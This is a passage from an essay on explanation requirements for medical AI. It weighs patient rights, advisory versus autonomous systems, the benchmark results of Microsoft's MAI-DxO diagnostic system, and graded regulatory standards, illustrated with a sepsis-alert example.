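The priest example is a strong argument for finding out what a model relies on, but a developer could do this before release and after each update. The example doesn't show that every clinician needs an explanation for every patient.

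### Reasons owed to patients

Some supporters of requiring explanations think an unexplained decision wrongs a patient even if it is correct. They argue that respecting people includes giving them reasons they can understand and challenge. Evidence that a system is accurate doesn't rebut this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on health outcomes.

Opponents reply that patients are owed reasons for the decision about their care, which is different from an account of how each tool works. A cardiologist can explain why she recommends surgery by describing the patient's symptoms and scans, even if software first drew her attention to the problem. This reply is convincing when the software supplies one piece of evidence among several, but much less so when a score largely determines who gets the last intensive care bed. A patient refused the bed can't show that the hospital applied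 its criteria wrongly if nobody knows what the software's criteria are.

The public also seems to value explanation more for some decisions than for others. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which people put accuracy first in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in areas such as criminal justice, where they were concerned about fairness. Allocating a scarce bed raises concerns about both accuracy and fairness.

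### Unexplained AI and AI that decides alone

Blackman and Veerapen's main criticism is that people arguing for explainability often confuse AI that nobody can explain with AI that makes decisions by itself. Either can occur without the other, since a hospital could let a simple, readable model order drugs automatically, or use an opaque network only to advise a doctor. Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments from fundamental rights and fairness convincing against opaque AI that decides alone, but not against opaque AI that advises.

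The distinction between software that advises and software that decides is sound, and it answers several of the arguments about consent and fairness. In practice, though, it depends on how much clinicians think for themselves. If doctors accept nearly all of a system's recommendations, the patient is in almost the same position as if the system had decided. Experiments on automation bias give good reason to expect this in some settings, so a hospital should measure how often its doctors overrule the software before describing it as only advisory.

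Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI to clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence and doctors remain free to depart from them. However, a guideline normally specifies which patients it covers, so a doctor can see when her patient is an exception, which she cannot do from a risk score alone.

### Whether doctors' own reasons are more faithful

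Opponents of requiring explanations often accuse supporters of a double standard. Abgrall and colleagues note that doctors may decide whom to admit to intensive care partly on intuition or implicit bias, which they cannot fully explain. If hospitals accept this from doctors, it seems unfair to reject software for the same fault.

The accusation depends on the assumption that doctors' stated reasons are no more faithful than a model's. Neither Abgrall and colleagues nor Blackman and Veerapen report an experiment that compares the two. Researchers could run one by giving doctors the headache case that Wong gave to language models, changing only the patient's postcode, and checking whether the recommendation changed and whether the doctors' notes mentioned the postcode. Without results for doctors and models on the same cases, it is unsafe to assume either that doctors would do better or that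 they would do just as badly.

Even if doctors' and software's explanations were equally unfaithful, there would be reasons to treat them differently. One doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, while a popular product can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. Colleagues can also question a doctor, who can be embarrassed by giving a reason one day and ignoring it the next. Software, however, is much easier to test. A developer can rerun the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a doctor who remembers the patient.

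These differences justify a higher standard of testing for software, but they are a weaker reason to demand more explanation from it. When a doctor says she started antibiotics because of a fever and falling blood pressure, her colleagues can check the chart and judge whether those signs support the treatment. They don't need to know whether the signs or her intuition produced the decision. Hospitals could apply the same standard to software by requiring its recommendations to come with evidence a clinician can check.

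### What a requirement could cost

A recent study suggests how much patients might lose if an explanation requirement kept an accurate system out of use. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft described in *Science* on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

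Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive, whereas most medical AI receives all the information at once. An earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the procedure:

1. The doctor or the system reads two or three sentences about the patient.
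2. They ask questions or order tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. If the original doctors never ordered a test, it makes up a realistic result.
3. They commit to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

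The gap between 83% and 36% is 47 extra correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases. Requiring explanations would mean losing those 47 diagnoses only if the alternative were a physician working alone. A fairer comparison would be with the best system that met the requirement, but the study doesn't include one.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is mathematically true, but the best explainable model might be equally good, and developers working with limited data don't necessarily find the best model of either type. The argument therefore can't show that a requirement would reduce performance in practice.

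An explainable system could also make up for lower accuracy if its explanations helped doctors catch its mistakes. If it scored 78% on the hard cases, doctors would have to correct 5 of its 22 mistakes in every 100 cases, or about 23%, without overruling any correct answers, to match a system that scored 83%. Trials with clinicians offer little evidence that current explanations would help doctors do this.

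How restrictive the requirement is also depends on what counts as an explanation. MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors discuss the case in words, so the system might easily satisfy a rule that required only readable reasons, though such a rule might accomplish little. A rule that required proof of faithfulness could exclude the system, since a plausible discussion doesn't show what produced the diagnosis.

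Simulated cases leave several things open:

- Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, although a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard.
- Every published case has a definite final diagnosis, so the hard cases can't show how often the system would order unnecessary tests for people with nothing seriously wrong.
- The language model gives clear answers in clinical language, while real patients may forget things or misunderstand the question.
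- The models may have read some of the published cases during training. The 2025 version of the study set aside the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this.
- Nobody received treatment, so the results don't show whether patients would live longer or suffer less.

Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with physicians'. Even tests on real cases do not always reproduce clinical use. In another 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues tested a different language model on 76 emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model only gave a second opinion on possible diagnoses and did not make decisions in real time or manage any patients.

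The results suggest that a blanket ban on opaque systems would be risky, but regulators can't use them to estimate how many patients it would harm.

### Graded standards

A rule could instead ask for more explanation in some situations than in others. Blackman and Veerapen's position amounts to a simple rule of this type, based on autonomy: an opaque system may advise a clinician but may not decide alone. Abgrall and colleagues set no formal levels, but they think the cost of an explanation can outweigh its benefit when a model has little impact or has already proved itself. Their arguments, with reversibility added, suggest a more detailed rule:

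- **Risk.** A system that could cause serious harm needs more evidence and more explanation than one that sorts appointment requests.
- **Time pressure.** If staff have only minutes, a long explanation is useless and the hospital has to rely more on earlier testing. Abgrall and colleagues mention a monitor that predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, without a simple physiological explanation.
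- **Reversibility.** Staff can easily undo a request for an extra blood test, but not an operation. The harder an action is to undo, the more a clinician should be able to check beforehand.
- **Audience.** The rule should say who each explanation is for, because one written for engineers won't help a clinician or a patient.

The two rules can give different results for the same software. Suppose a hospital uses a program that estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sends an alert about a woman who had bowel surgery two days earlier.

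Under the autonomy rule, the program doesn't have to explain the alert as long as a doctor decides what to do. The hospital needs to know how the developer trained the program and how well it works for patients recovering from surgery.

Under the detailed rule, the requirement depends on what the alert leads to. If it only prompts a nurse to check on the woman, evidence of accuracy is enough, because the check is quick and harmless. If it recommends antibiotics, the doctor should see the few measurements that raised the risk most, with the time of each. The doctor could then notice that a worrying blood result came from before the operation. Abgrall and colleagues describe models by Lauritsen and colleagues that already give early warnings of sepsis along with the factors behind each patient's prediction. The hospital would review the full list of variables before installing the program,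 and the doctor would explain the treatment to the woman in ordinary medical terms.

| What the program does | Rule based on autonomy | Rule based on risk, time, reversibility and audience |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a nurse to check the patient | Evidence of accuracy | Evidence of accuracy |
| Recommends antibiotics to a doctor | Evidence of accuracy | Evidence of accuracy, plus a few measurements the doctor can check |
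| Orders antibiotics by itself | Not allowed if opaque | Stricter testing, a review of its variables beforehand, and time for a doctor to cancel |
| Gives a low score that a doctor uses to move a patient out of intensive care | Evidence of accuracy | A fuller explanation, because there is time to read it and the patient may want to object |

The autonomy rule is easier to enforce, but it applies the same requirements to a request for a routine check and a decision about an intensive care bed. The detailed rule handles these cases better, although regulators would have to decide how much risk or time pressure changes the requirements.

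Neither rule would make explanations useful for the patients the program misses. If the woman had sepsis and her score stayed low, no alert would appear and her doctor would have no explanation to read. The hospital could find such cases only by comparing the program's scores with what later happened to its patients.
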